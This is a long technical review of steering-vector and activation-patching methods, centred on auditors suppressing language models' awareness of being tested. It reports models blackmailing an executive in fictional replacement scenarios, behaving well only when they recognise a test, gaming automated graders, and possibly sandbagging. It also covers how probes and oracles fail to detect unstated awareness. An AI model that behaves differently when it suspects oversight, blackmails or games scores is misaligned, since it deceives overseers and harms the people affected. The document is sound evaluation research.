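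Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tried adding such a direction instead. They studied the realisation effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in shares they haven't sold, and less after one they have settled. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and used 756 pairs to build a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

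The vector distinguished new prompts well. The settled prompt had the higher reading in 91% of 756 further pairs and in 93% of 28 pairs written by another company's model. It had the higher reading in 81% of the 324 pairs used for steering, which were about casinos and investments.

In the steering test, they added the vector at the last token and asked Gemma to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. A push of 50 towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and a push of 50 towards "open" raised it by 12. Three stronger pushes towards "settled" raised it by 8 to 15 francs. The median change was zero in every case. Within pairs, differences in the reading were almost uncorrelated with differences in the wager (0.07).

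Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes weren't too weak, because even weak pushes in opposite directions should have opposite effects. But that argument holds only if the effects are larger than the noise, and they give no confidence intervals. They also asked the model to classify each outcome as open or settled, the judgement that the vector should affect most directly. A push of 100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. This check used a slightly different vector, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Even so, a vector that barely changes the classification may be a poor intervention at that layer and token. The experiment is good evidence that this readable direction doesn't control risk-taking, but weak evidence that Gemma never uses the information.

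### An intervention that opens an unused pathway

A direction can also fail in the opposite way, by producing the right behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This problem came to light in experiments that swap activations between two inputs. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the model answers "Paris", the component probably plays a part in recalling the city. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. They can also limit the swap to a single direction v of length one:

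h′ = h + (h_source·v − h·v)v

where h is the activation on the current input and h_source is the stored one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only the third unit carries the input through to the output. The first unit also copies the input, but the output does not depend on that unit. The second unit could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. The table shows what happens when values from a run with input 5 replace those in a run with input 1.

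| What is swapped | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the readings along the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The formula multiplies their difference, 4/√2, by the direction, which adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units. The readings differ only because of the first unit, and the output changes only because of the second. Swapping either unit by itself would not change the output. A tester who looked only at the output would find this direction just as good as the third unit.

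The two swaps stop giving the same result when the context changes. Suppose on a new kind of input, the first unit stays at 1 whatever x is. The network still works, because its output ignores that unit, and swapping the third unit still gives 5. But swapping along the diagonal direction now does nothing, because both inputs have the same value along it. That swap relied on the first unit varying with x, a correlation the network's output doesn't depend on.

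Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the milk to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The model represents whether that name came first or second. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after it. Each was trained so that replacing the activation's component along it with the component from a sentence with the opposite name order would make the model choose the wrong name. Earlier research had found that the MLP contributed almost nothing to this task.

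They then removed the part of the MLP direction that couldn't affect anything later in the model, and repeated the swap with what was left. The direction can have such a part because the MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

| What is swapped | Share of the preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
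|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the entire MLP, which includes that direction, had almost none. The toy network behaves the same way if we treat its first two units as a component. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual stream direction, unlike the MLP direction, as a faithful representation of name order.

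They also show that editing a fact as ROME does can activate an unused pathway of this kind. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the training method that found the directions. They argue that activations naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will usually have an ignored part, and removing that part may weaken a genuine effect.

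They try to demonstrate this on the toy network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas swapping along the full direction raises it to 5. The test would therefore reject the one direction that both sides regard as correct.

This shortfall, however, comes from the length of the remainder. The swapping formula needs a vector of length one, and when (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to that length, the output is 5. The diagonal direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes. The test therefore fails on this network because it accepts both directions, not because it rejects the good one. Makelov and colleagues call the toy network's distinctions artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates exchanges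 the roles of the two directions. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so comparing one direction with the whole MLP is more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also consider an effect on 4.2% of answers too small to count as a finding. They warn that the preference measure can exaggerate, because lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing an answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups agree closely on the data and on which direction to trust. For a tester, a direction that has a much larger effect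 than the component containing it is a warning sign.

### States that no prompt produces

Every input to the toy network gives hidden-unit values of the form (x, 0, x), so no input could produce (3, 2, 1). In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost certainly no input alone could produce a language model's steered activations either.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one activation. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering moves the model off one of them. To land on another, it would have to make the following distance zero:

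g = |r′ − (r + v)|²

Here r + v is the steered activation on the original prompt, and r′ is the ordinary activation on some other prompt.

In the proof, g is a function of the model's weights. If the MLPs use smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if g is above zero for even one set of weights, randomly drawn weights give a match with probability zero. An earlier result extends this to weights trained for a finite number of steps. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will almost certainly fail to match at the next.

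For difference-in-means vectors, the proof needs further assumptions about the contrasting prompts. Each set must contain at least two prompts, the prompts must not all be the same length, and no position can have the same token in every prompt in a set. Mishra and colleagues say that practical datasets meet these conditions. Taken literally, the last condition fails for most chat models, because their prompts all begin with the same formatting tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one suitable set of weights, but the published construction doesn't cover this case.

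A more serious limitation is that the theorem excludes only exact matches. Suppose the possible activations lay on a line, 0.001 apart. Shifting one of them by 0.31416 would not produce an exact match, but the result would be within 0.0005 of a possible activation, and later layers might hardly respond to the difference. The theorem also doesn't account for the rounding that computers apply to every activation.

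The experiments give some idea of how far away the steered activations are. Mishra and colleagues used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, a refusal vector and an "evil" vector, and ten prompts for each vector. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that matches. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered ones it failed at the first token, and the nearest candidates were far away. Failing at the first token is easy because no text comes before it, so it has only as many possible activations as the vocabulary has tokens. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as if unsteered.

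They also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompt and the vector had similar effects on refusal but put the model in different internal states. Making a model misbehave by steering therefore doesn't show that a user could do the same with a prompt.

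An intervention can put the model in an unreachable state and still use the normal mechanism. In the toy network, swapping the third unit uses the normal route but gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Nearly every intervention puts the model in such a state, so we can't use the theorem to tell which ones use the normal mechanism and which bypass it.

### Tests of the mechanism

Suppose a team claims that its toxicity vector works by lowering an internal variable for hostility. The variable is sufficient if setting it is enough to change the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour can't occur without it. A variable can meet one condition without meeting the other. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction was enough to switch the language of a model's output, but removing it did not fully suppress that language, particularly when it was Spanish, which shares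 a script with English. The model apparently represents language in more than one direction.

Sufficiency shows that the team can change the behaviour, but not that it has found the mechanism the model uses, since the diagonal direction in the toy network is sufficient too. If ablating the variable removes the behaviour, that is evidence that the model was using the variable, unless the ablation damaged the model more generally. If the behaviour survives, the variable may still matter, because another direction may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity, and add that showing that a mechanism is the only one would also require ruling out the alternatives.

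Random controls help rule out general damage to the model. The experimenter repeats the intervention with random directions of the same size and checks that they don't have the same effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used such controls on a model with 160 million parameters that, at one stage of training, did worse than chance at choosing between names. A direction in the model's activations encoded whether a name had appeared before. If this direction had caused the errors, removing it should have reduced them, but removing it made the model worse. Random directions, directions perpendicular to the original and directions fitted to shuffled labels all had almost no effect. The original direction therefore did influence the choice, but in the opposite way to the proposed explanation.

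The number of controls limits how strong this evidence can be. If the chosen intervention has a larger effect than each of 200 random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/201, or about 0.5%. But random directions are a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses. For the toxicity vector, a stricter control would be a formality vector of the same length. If it lowers toxicity just as much, the team has little reason to attribute the drop to hostility.

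Swapping activations between matched inputs is a more precise test. The team could write a hostile and a friendly version of each message and swap their hostility readings. The two versions need to be equally formal, because otherwise the swap may transfer formality as well. Every reading then comes from a real input, and the team doesn't have to choose an intervention strength. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts. The figures of 70% and 4% from Wu and colleagues are scores of this kind. A high score supports the hypothesis for pairs like those tested.

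Directions trained to produce the desired output need extra care. Wu and colleagues criticise a factual recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues that trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only supply the answer to that pair. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

If a vector controls the variable it is named for, it should also affect other tasks that depend on that variable. For example, we might expect a hostility vector built from the model's own replies to change how the model rates the hostility of someone else's message. If the ratings change, it is less likely that the vector works through something other than hostility, although a vector that changes formality could affect them too. If the ratings stay the same, the model may use separate variables for writing and for rating.

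### How much of the effect passes through the variable

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a given variable, called the mediator. To use it, the team must be able to read hostility at a layer after the one where it adds the vector, and to set that reading to values from another run. The figures here are invented.

| Vector | Hostility reading | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
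| Off | As it comes | 60% |
| On | As it comes | 20% |
| On | Held at its values without the vector | 50% |
| Off | Set to its values with the vector | 30% |

The vector's total effect is 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points. Its direct effect, measured with hostility held fixed so that the vector can work only by other routes, is 50 − 60 = −10 points. Its indirect effect, measured by changing only the hostility reading, is 30 − 60 = −30 points, so three quarters of the reduction passes through hostility. If the third row had been 25%, most of the reduction would have occurred with hostility held fixed, which would be evidence against the team's explanation.

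The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. If lowering hostility and raising formality could each bring toxic replies down to 20% on their own, both of the last two rows would be 20%. The direct and indirect effects would then each be −40 points, so the team should report both instead of subtracting one from the total to get the other.

If the reading captures only part of the model's hostility variable, the rest can still change while the reading is held fixed, and the analysis will understate mediation. If the reading also picks up formality, the analysis will overstate mediation. The team should therefore check the reading with a swap test on matched inputs before using it as a mediator. The team should also avoid using the steering vector as the mediator. Holding the activations fixed along that vector, at the layer where the team adds it, cancels the addition,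 so the effect disappears whatever the mechanism. The last two runs also combine values that may never occur together in ordinary use, which could activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

### Whether a useful handle has to be natural

An operator who only wants less toxic replies can accept a steering vector that works by making replies more formal, as long as it passes tests on the messages the operator receives. It hardly matters whether the vector leaves the model in a natural state, because almost no intervention does.

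Outcome tests detect failures only on the inputs somebody thought to include. Joshi and colleagues, for example, cite model edits that reverted when researchers rephrased the prompt. Mechanism tests are therefore worth considering even for an operator who cares only about outcomes, because knowing how the vector works helps the operator choose the right inputs. If it works through formality, the operator should try hostile messages in academic or legal language, and a vector that passes may be good enough despite its misleading name.

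For an auditor, the mechanism behind an intervention's effect can matter more than the size of the effect. Suppose an auditor uses a steering vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, to find out how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If the vector also weakens refusal, the model may misbehave more often for that reason alone. The vector could then raise misbehaviour on every prompt and still mislead the auditor about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

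## A worked case: suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, a company may test it in a fictional office where it learns that it is about to be replaced and is given material it could use to blackmail an executive. If the model behaves well, the testers want to know whether it would do the same in a real office, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only for that reason.

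Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is stated when the model writes, usually in its reasoning, that it may be facing a test, and unstated when the model recognises the test without writing so. Stated awareness is easy to count, but the count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only these statements would have made the newer model look less aware. However, the testers' question may have suggested the answer, so the 45.5% doesn't measure what the model recognised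 during the task.

Auditors therefore try to suppress the awareness itself and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### The audits of Claude

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known case. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training. Sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also became active more often. The researchers steered against these latents and against vectors built from contrasting sentences, such as one presenting a scenario as fiction and another presenting it as real. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%, the figure DeepMind's interpretability team later cited.

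The rise is a good reason to distrust the original zero, but it is weaker evidence that 8% is the right figure. A model may treat a scenario as fictional without thinking that anyone is testing it, so a fiction vector doesn't isolate awareness of a test. If the vector also removed some of the model's caution directly, that would have raised the rate too.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on inhibiting the model's representations of being tested. It covers automated audits under steering, blackmail-style agentic scenarios, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. The biology test can help detect a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, because suppressing that recognition should raise the model's score.

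*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage on the results, apparently from this card. A vector that contrasted testing with conversation lowered stated awareness and moderately raised misaligned behaviour. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both measures.

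Random vectors of the same size had weak effects, so the size of the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The weak effects of the other vectors are harder to interpret. If they were also meant to represent awareness of being tested, either they failed to capture it or the successful vector contained something else as well. Choosing the vector with the largest effect makes sense for an auditor looking for problems, but it probably overstates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, just as tuning a vector's strength on the test data overstates its effect.

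Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treated measuring a model's unstated awareness of being tested and suppressing that awareness as separate tasks. It also covered unstated awareness of graders in the model's training transcripts. A model that works out how a program will score its answer may aim for the score instead of the task.

A model's beliefs about its grader may affect its behaviour in unexpected ways. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a forum post, describes a vector built from pairs of prompts, one promising automated grading and the other human grading. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with this vector changed how often it acted violently, stated falsehoods, gamed scores and showed Machiavellian traits. A follow-up comparison suggests that most of the misaligned behaviour came from adding the idea of an automated grader, and little from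 removing the idea of a human one. The researchers are confident in the results but unsure how to interpret them. An auditor who subtracts a "test" vector may well be changing the model's expectations about grading too.

### Vectors from unrelated sentences

Anyone with enough hardware can steer GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, whereas only Anthropic can steer Claude. UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, using the blackmail scenario. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's forum post, the team also built control vectors from sentences unrelated to testing. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

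The shelf vector reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation and deployment did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, while steering towards the top shelf made it mention being tested often and stopped the blackmail entirely. The source is a machine-written summary that gives no rates, which is weak support for such an important claim, so an auditor should check the team's own post before relying on the finding.

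If the finding is right, general damage can't explain it, because damage would not push behaviour in opposite directions. The vector came from a single pair of sentences, and the team reportedly added it at every layer, as Anthropic did, so small overlaps with other directions could add up. The model may also be about as likely to blackmail as not in this scenario, in which case a modest push in almost any direction would determine what it does.

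Under the shelf vector, stated awareness rose when blackmail fell, which suggests another explanation, more favourable to the auditors. The vector may have changed the model's awareness by accident, which may in turn have changed the blackmail rate. The connection between awareness and good behaviour would then be real, although nobody would have guessed it from the sentences used to build the vector. The comparison with an unrelated vector can't distinguish this from a direct effect on blackmail. Mediation analysis could, if the auditor had a reliable measure of awareness.

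The GLM-5 result is compatible with the weak random controls on Opus 4.6. Unlike a random direction, a vector computed from real sentences lies along directions the model uses. Unrelated sentences are therefore a stricter control, if the tester uses many pairs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended vector raises the blackmail rate from 10% to 30%, and that the tester also tries 20 unrelated vectors of the same length. If six of them change the rate by 20 points or more in either direction, then seven of the 21 vectors, or a third, have an effect at least as large as the intended vector's. The tester then has little reason to attribute the effect to the vector's meaning. If none of the 20 comes close, the figure is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A tester who tries only one unrelated vector, such as the shelf vector, can't tell whether its effect is typical.

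The summary also reports that effects didn't always grow steadily with steering strength. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments likely show that the model really does adjust its behaviour to tests, but wants more work before anyone bases a safety claim on them. In early experiments, vectors that changed the model's view of the test's purpose seemed at least as effective as those that hid the test.

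### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

We cannot tell from the Claude and GLM-5 experiments whether the misbehaviour rate measured under steering is too low, too high or correct, because nobody knows how often these models would misbehave in a real office. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model and choosing how it would behave when tested and when deployed.

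The researchers first trained a language model on documents that described it as using Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in a program that specify what kind of data each variable holds.) The model also learned to treat interactions with a fictional company as evaluations. The researchers could then include that cue in a prompt, steer the model towards deployment behaviour, and check whether it stopped using type hints. Steering made the model act more as if it were deployed, even with the cue still in the prompt.

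Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a model uses type hints in 80% of its programs when the cue is present and in 10% when it is absent. If steering lowers the first figure to 24%, then

share of the gap closed = (80 − 24)/(80 − 10) = 80%

If steering lowers it to 2%, the vector has overshot, and the steered model behaves less like the deployed one than it would have with weaker steering. The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 knew that the rate was zero without steering and about 8% with it, but they did not know the true rate, the counterpart to the 10%. They would have overshot if the true rate was 3%, and closed less than half of the gap if it was 20%.

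Another advantage of type hints is that they are harmless, so a vector that only weakened refusal wouldn't make a coding assistant leave them out. But a vector that made code more casual might. Steering a second model, trained to use type hints everywhere, would show whether the vector removes them for a reason like that.

The design's weakness is that the awareness is artificial. The trained model detects the test from one company's name and responds with a single habit learned from documents. A frontier model may combine many faint cues, such as a suspiciously convenient email or a placeholder web address, and become more cautious in general. The trained model is therefore a fair but easy test of a vector. A vector that fails on it probably shouldn't be used in an audit, and one that succeeds may still fail on a frontier model.

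### Holding neurons at their ordinary level

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined the intervention's effect more closely than anyone else has. They worked with single neurons instead of a vector. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP, just before the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. They studied Alibaba's QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model has about 1.77 million neurons.

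They gave the models harmful requests, and a judge model marked the sentences of reasoning in which they suspected a test. For every neuron, Feng and colleagues then compared its activity at the tokens of those sentences with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning:

d = (mean in marked sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

A neuron with means of 2 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has d = 1.5. The researchers ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d and held the top ones at their mean from the unmarked text, which is 0.5 in this example. They did this for every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. This removes the difference associated with suspecting a test but keeps the neuron's average contribution. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers.

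In the main experiments, fixing 5,000 neurons (about 0.3% of the total) lowered the rate of stated awareness from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing the random neurons had little effect. The method also worked on requests other than those used to find the neurons. The QwQ neurons were found with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models with tools, and they also suppressed stated awareness on SorryBench, a set of unsafe questions. On a third benchmark, with every test cue switched on, fixing only 1,000 neurons lowered the rate of stated awareness from 18.7% to 2.7%.

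QwQ's general ability changed little with 5,000 neurons fixed. It scored 66.8% on hard science questions (66.0% before), 84.0% on mathematics (unchanged) and 88.1% on following instructions (86.7% before). These figures come from 100 questions per test and two runs, so they rule out a large drop but not a loss of a few points.

The model also rarely returned to the idea of a test. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues took the reasoning up to the first sentence that mentioned a test and let the model continue from there. It mentioned a test again in 7.2% of ordinary continuations and in 1.0% to 2.9% of those with neurons held fixed.

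In OLMo 3, stated awareness of being tested was about equally common after each of the first two stages of post-training and much more common after reinforcement learning. This agrees with the rise reported during Sonnet 4.5's post-training, and suggests that auditors will need a way to handle test awareness for as long as companies train models this way.

### Where the fall in refusal comes from

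Feng and colleagues also found that QwQ refused fewer harmful requests with its awareness neurons held fixed. The intervention could have caused this in several ways, and not all of them would let an auditor treat the result as the model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. The model may refuse less because its reasoning no longer contains a sentence about a test. It may have lost an awareness it never put into words. Or the neurons may contribute to refusal directly, whatever the model believes about its situation.

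To test the last of these, they computed a refusal direction r at each layer, of length one, from prompts that the model usually refused and prompts that it usually answered. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to an MLP's output. They applied the ablation formula to this change, which removes the part that lies along r:

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·r)r

If Δ is (−3, 2) and r is (1, 0), the corrected change is (0, 2). The MLP then contributes as much to refusal as it would have without the intervention, and the rest of the change stays the same.

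One AgentHarm task was to post hateful comments about refugees. The unaltered model wrote that the user might be testing it and refused. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, it published the comments through the benchmark's simulated tools. With the refusal component preserved, it refused again, citing its guidelines but not mentioning a test.

On SorryBench, comparing these three conditions allowed Feng and colleagues to divide up the fall in refusal. The brackets give 95% intervals.

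| Neurons held fixed | Fall in refusal (percentage points) | Share from replies that had stated awareness | Share from other replies | Share along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The missing statements therefore explain at most 4% to 10% of the fall, and preserving the refusal component restores about half of it. The rest may come from unstated awareness or from any other internal change, since the calculation can't separate them.

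The intervals for 5,000 neurons are so wide that those shares mean little. On questions where the model never stated any awareness, refusal fell by 3.1 points with 5,000 awareness neurons fixed, only 1.4 points more than with random neurons. The evidence is much better at 10,000 neurons and above. With 30,000 awareness neurons fixed, refusal on these questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when random neurons were fixed.

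The small share for missing statements is to be expected, because only about 8% of the unaltered replies contained such a statement, and a cause that operates in so few replies will usually have a small share of the total. Comparing the average change per reply is fairer. With 10,000 neurons fixed and the refusal component preserved, refusal fell by about 3 points in replies that had stated awareness and by a little over 2 in the others. Removing the statement seems to have made little difference even in replies that had one, though this estimate rests on 108 replies.

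A steering vector did worse on the same model. Feng and colleagues built it from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". On AgentHarm, the vector lowered refusal from 31.0% to 23.1%, but it lowered stated awareness only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a difference that chance could explain. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusal by about as much, to 22.3%, and lowered stated awareness to 1.5%. A vector deserves suspicion when it changes refusal much more than the awareness it is meant to suppress. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the neurons had been found on AgentHarm and the vector had not, and Feng and colleagues fully tested only one steering strength. On SorryBench, the vector lowered stated awareness more convincingly, from 9.2% to 3.5%.

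### Which refusal rate to believe

Feng and colleagues recommend preserving the refusal component when suppressing awareness in safety tests. This is the right correction if the neurons respond to several things, such as signs of a test and signs of harm. Holding them fixed would then remove some of the caution the model would show in real use, and the audit would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

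But the refusal component may also be how awareness makes the model cautious. Suppose that recognising a test makes these neurons more active, and that they then push the model towards refusal. In real use, the model wouldn't recognise a test, so the neurons would stay at their ordinary level and the push would be missing. The plain intervention would reproduce this correctly, while the corrected one would restore the push and make the model look safer than it is.

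The decomposition can't show which account is true, because both predict that about half of the fall lies along the refusal direction. With 10,000 neurons fixed, QwQ refused 54.0% of the SorryBench requests under the plain intervention and 57.3% under the corrected one, compared with 59.7% with no intervention. Until someone establishes which account is true, an auditor should report both figures. Researchers could test this by training a model like the one Hua and colleagues used to refuse more often under evaluation. They would know its true refusal rate and could see which intervention came closer to it.

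A gentler intervention avoids part of the problem. On AgentHarm, fixing only 1,000 neurons significantly reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and left refusal close to its original level. However, the model may still have recognised the test and just stopped mentioning it.

### Awareness that the model does not state

Some of the neurons clearly help produce the word "test". Feng and colleagues applied the logit lens to 20 of the most selective ones, and for nine of them, at least half of the ten highest-scoring words were related to tests. Fixing 30,000 neurons reduced the share of AgentHarm replies whose reasoning contained "testing" from 13.9% to 0.2%. An intervention that only blocked test-related words would produce the same result.

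They therefore checked the activations with a linear probe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had introduced such probes, trained to distinguish test contexts from deployment contexts, and found that they classified existing safety evaluations as tests. In QwQ, the best probe gave a test text a higher score than a deployment text 81% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because Feng and colleagues chose the best layer using the same 120 texts.

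When they ran the same passages of stated awareness through the model with 30,000 awareness neurons fixed, the probe's score fell by 4.1, compared with 0.5 when they fixed random neurons instead. The text was identical, so the fall must reflect an internal change. On prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the score fell by 2.0 with the awareness neurons fixed and by 1.1 with random ones. This second test matters more for unstated awareness, and more than half of the effect it found could come from disturbing any 30,000 neurons. The probe also reads the input to the model's last layer, where activations may largely reflect the words the model is about to write.

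It is doubtful that any current method can detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't state it. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning. An observer who knows what the sign means can therefore see which prompts the model took for tests. They tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of a refined logit lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently did better than chance at predicting the sign from activations recorded before it appeared.

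This matters for the audits because, according to the passage Ivanov quotes, Anthropic used an activation oracle to estimate unstated awareness in the blackmail scenario. If such readings are unreliable, a low reading after steering is weak evidence that the model is no longer aware of being tested.

However, Donnelly and colleagues' model is better at recognising exams than safety tests. With a system prompt that reminded it of its habit, it produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from the academic test MMLU, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from one safety benchmark and 0.2% of scenarios like the blackmail one. It also did so in 14.8% of real users' conversations. The methods may have failed partly because recognising an exam question works differently inside the model from suspecting a trap. A method could still work on the suspicion that matters in an audit, but nobody has a labelled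 set of cases that could show this.

### Making the test harder to recognise

Auditors can also improve the test instead of altering the model. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment whose transcripts none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Because this approach changes nothing inside the model, it can't disturb a refusal direction or introduce steering that the model might notice. The researchers list the range of scenarios and evaluation awareness itself among its limits. A model that can't reliably sort transcripts when asked might still act on a suspicion in a few of them, and some dangers, such as a chance to seize control of a company's servers, are hard to stage convincingly.

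Realistic tests and interventions are most useful together. If a model behaves well in a realistic test, and still does when auditors use several methods to suppress its awareness of being tested, each result makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. If it misbehaves only under one vector, the auditors should try unrelated vectors before drawing a conclusion. They should also check whether the model can detect the steering. The forum post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* presents a prototype tool that searches for steering strengths that work without the model detecting them. Whether such strengths exist depends heavily on the model and the concept.

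### Tests passed, failed and not run

The last column says which experiment each result comes from. "Not run" refers to the neuron intervention, which has had the most thorough testing.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers stated awareness on average | Passed | Steered Claude models; at most 1.4% left with 5,000 neurons fixed |
| Does better than a prompt | Not run | Feng and colleagues compared the neurons only with a steering vector |
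| Works on nearly every input, without reversals | Not run | Feng and colleagues give average rates |
| Works on new inputs | Passed for harmful requests | Neurons found on AgentHarm also worked on two other benchmarks |
| Preserves general ability | Passed on small samples | Science, mathematics and instruction-following in QwQ |
| Preserves refusal | Failed | Refusal fell by 5.7 points with 10,000 neurons fixed |
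| Has more effect than unrelated interventions | Conflicting | Random controls were weak on Claude; a shelf vector was reportedly strong on GLM-5 |
| Reproduces known deployment behaviour | Passed in an easy setting | The type-hint model of Hua and colleagues |
| Works by changing awareness | Unresolved | About half of the fall in refusal lies along the refusal direction |
| Removes unstated awareness | Unresolved | The probe's score fell, but Donnelly and colleagues found such readings unreliable |
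| Withstands inputs designed to defeat it | Not run | No prompts adapted to the intervention |
| Survives further training | Not run | Feng and colleagues found new neurons for each version of OLMo 3 |

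## Methods designed to hold across a wider range of inputs

Most interventions tested so far push a trained model in the same direction for every input, which explains many of their failures. Some newer methods intervene during training. Others protect chosen behaviours from the push or apply it only where needed, and one company has trained a model whose outputs pass through named concepts.

### Changing what a model learns

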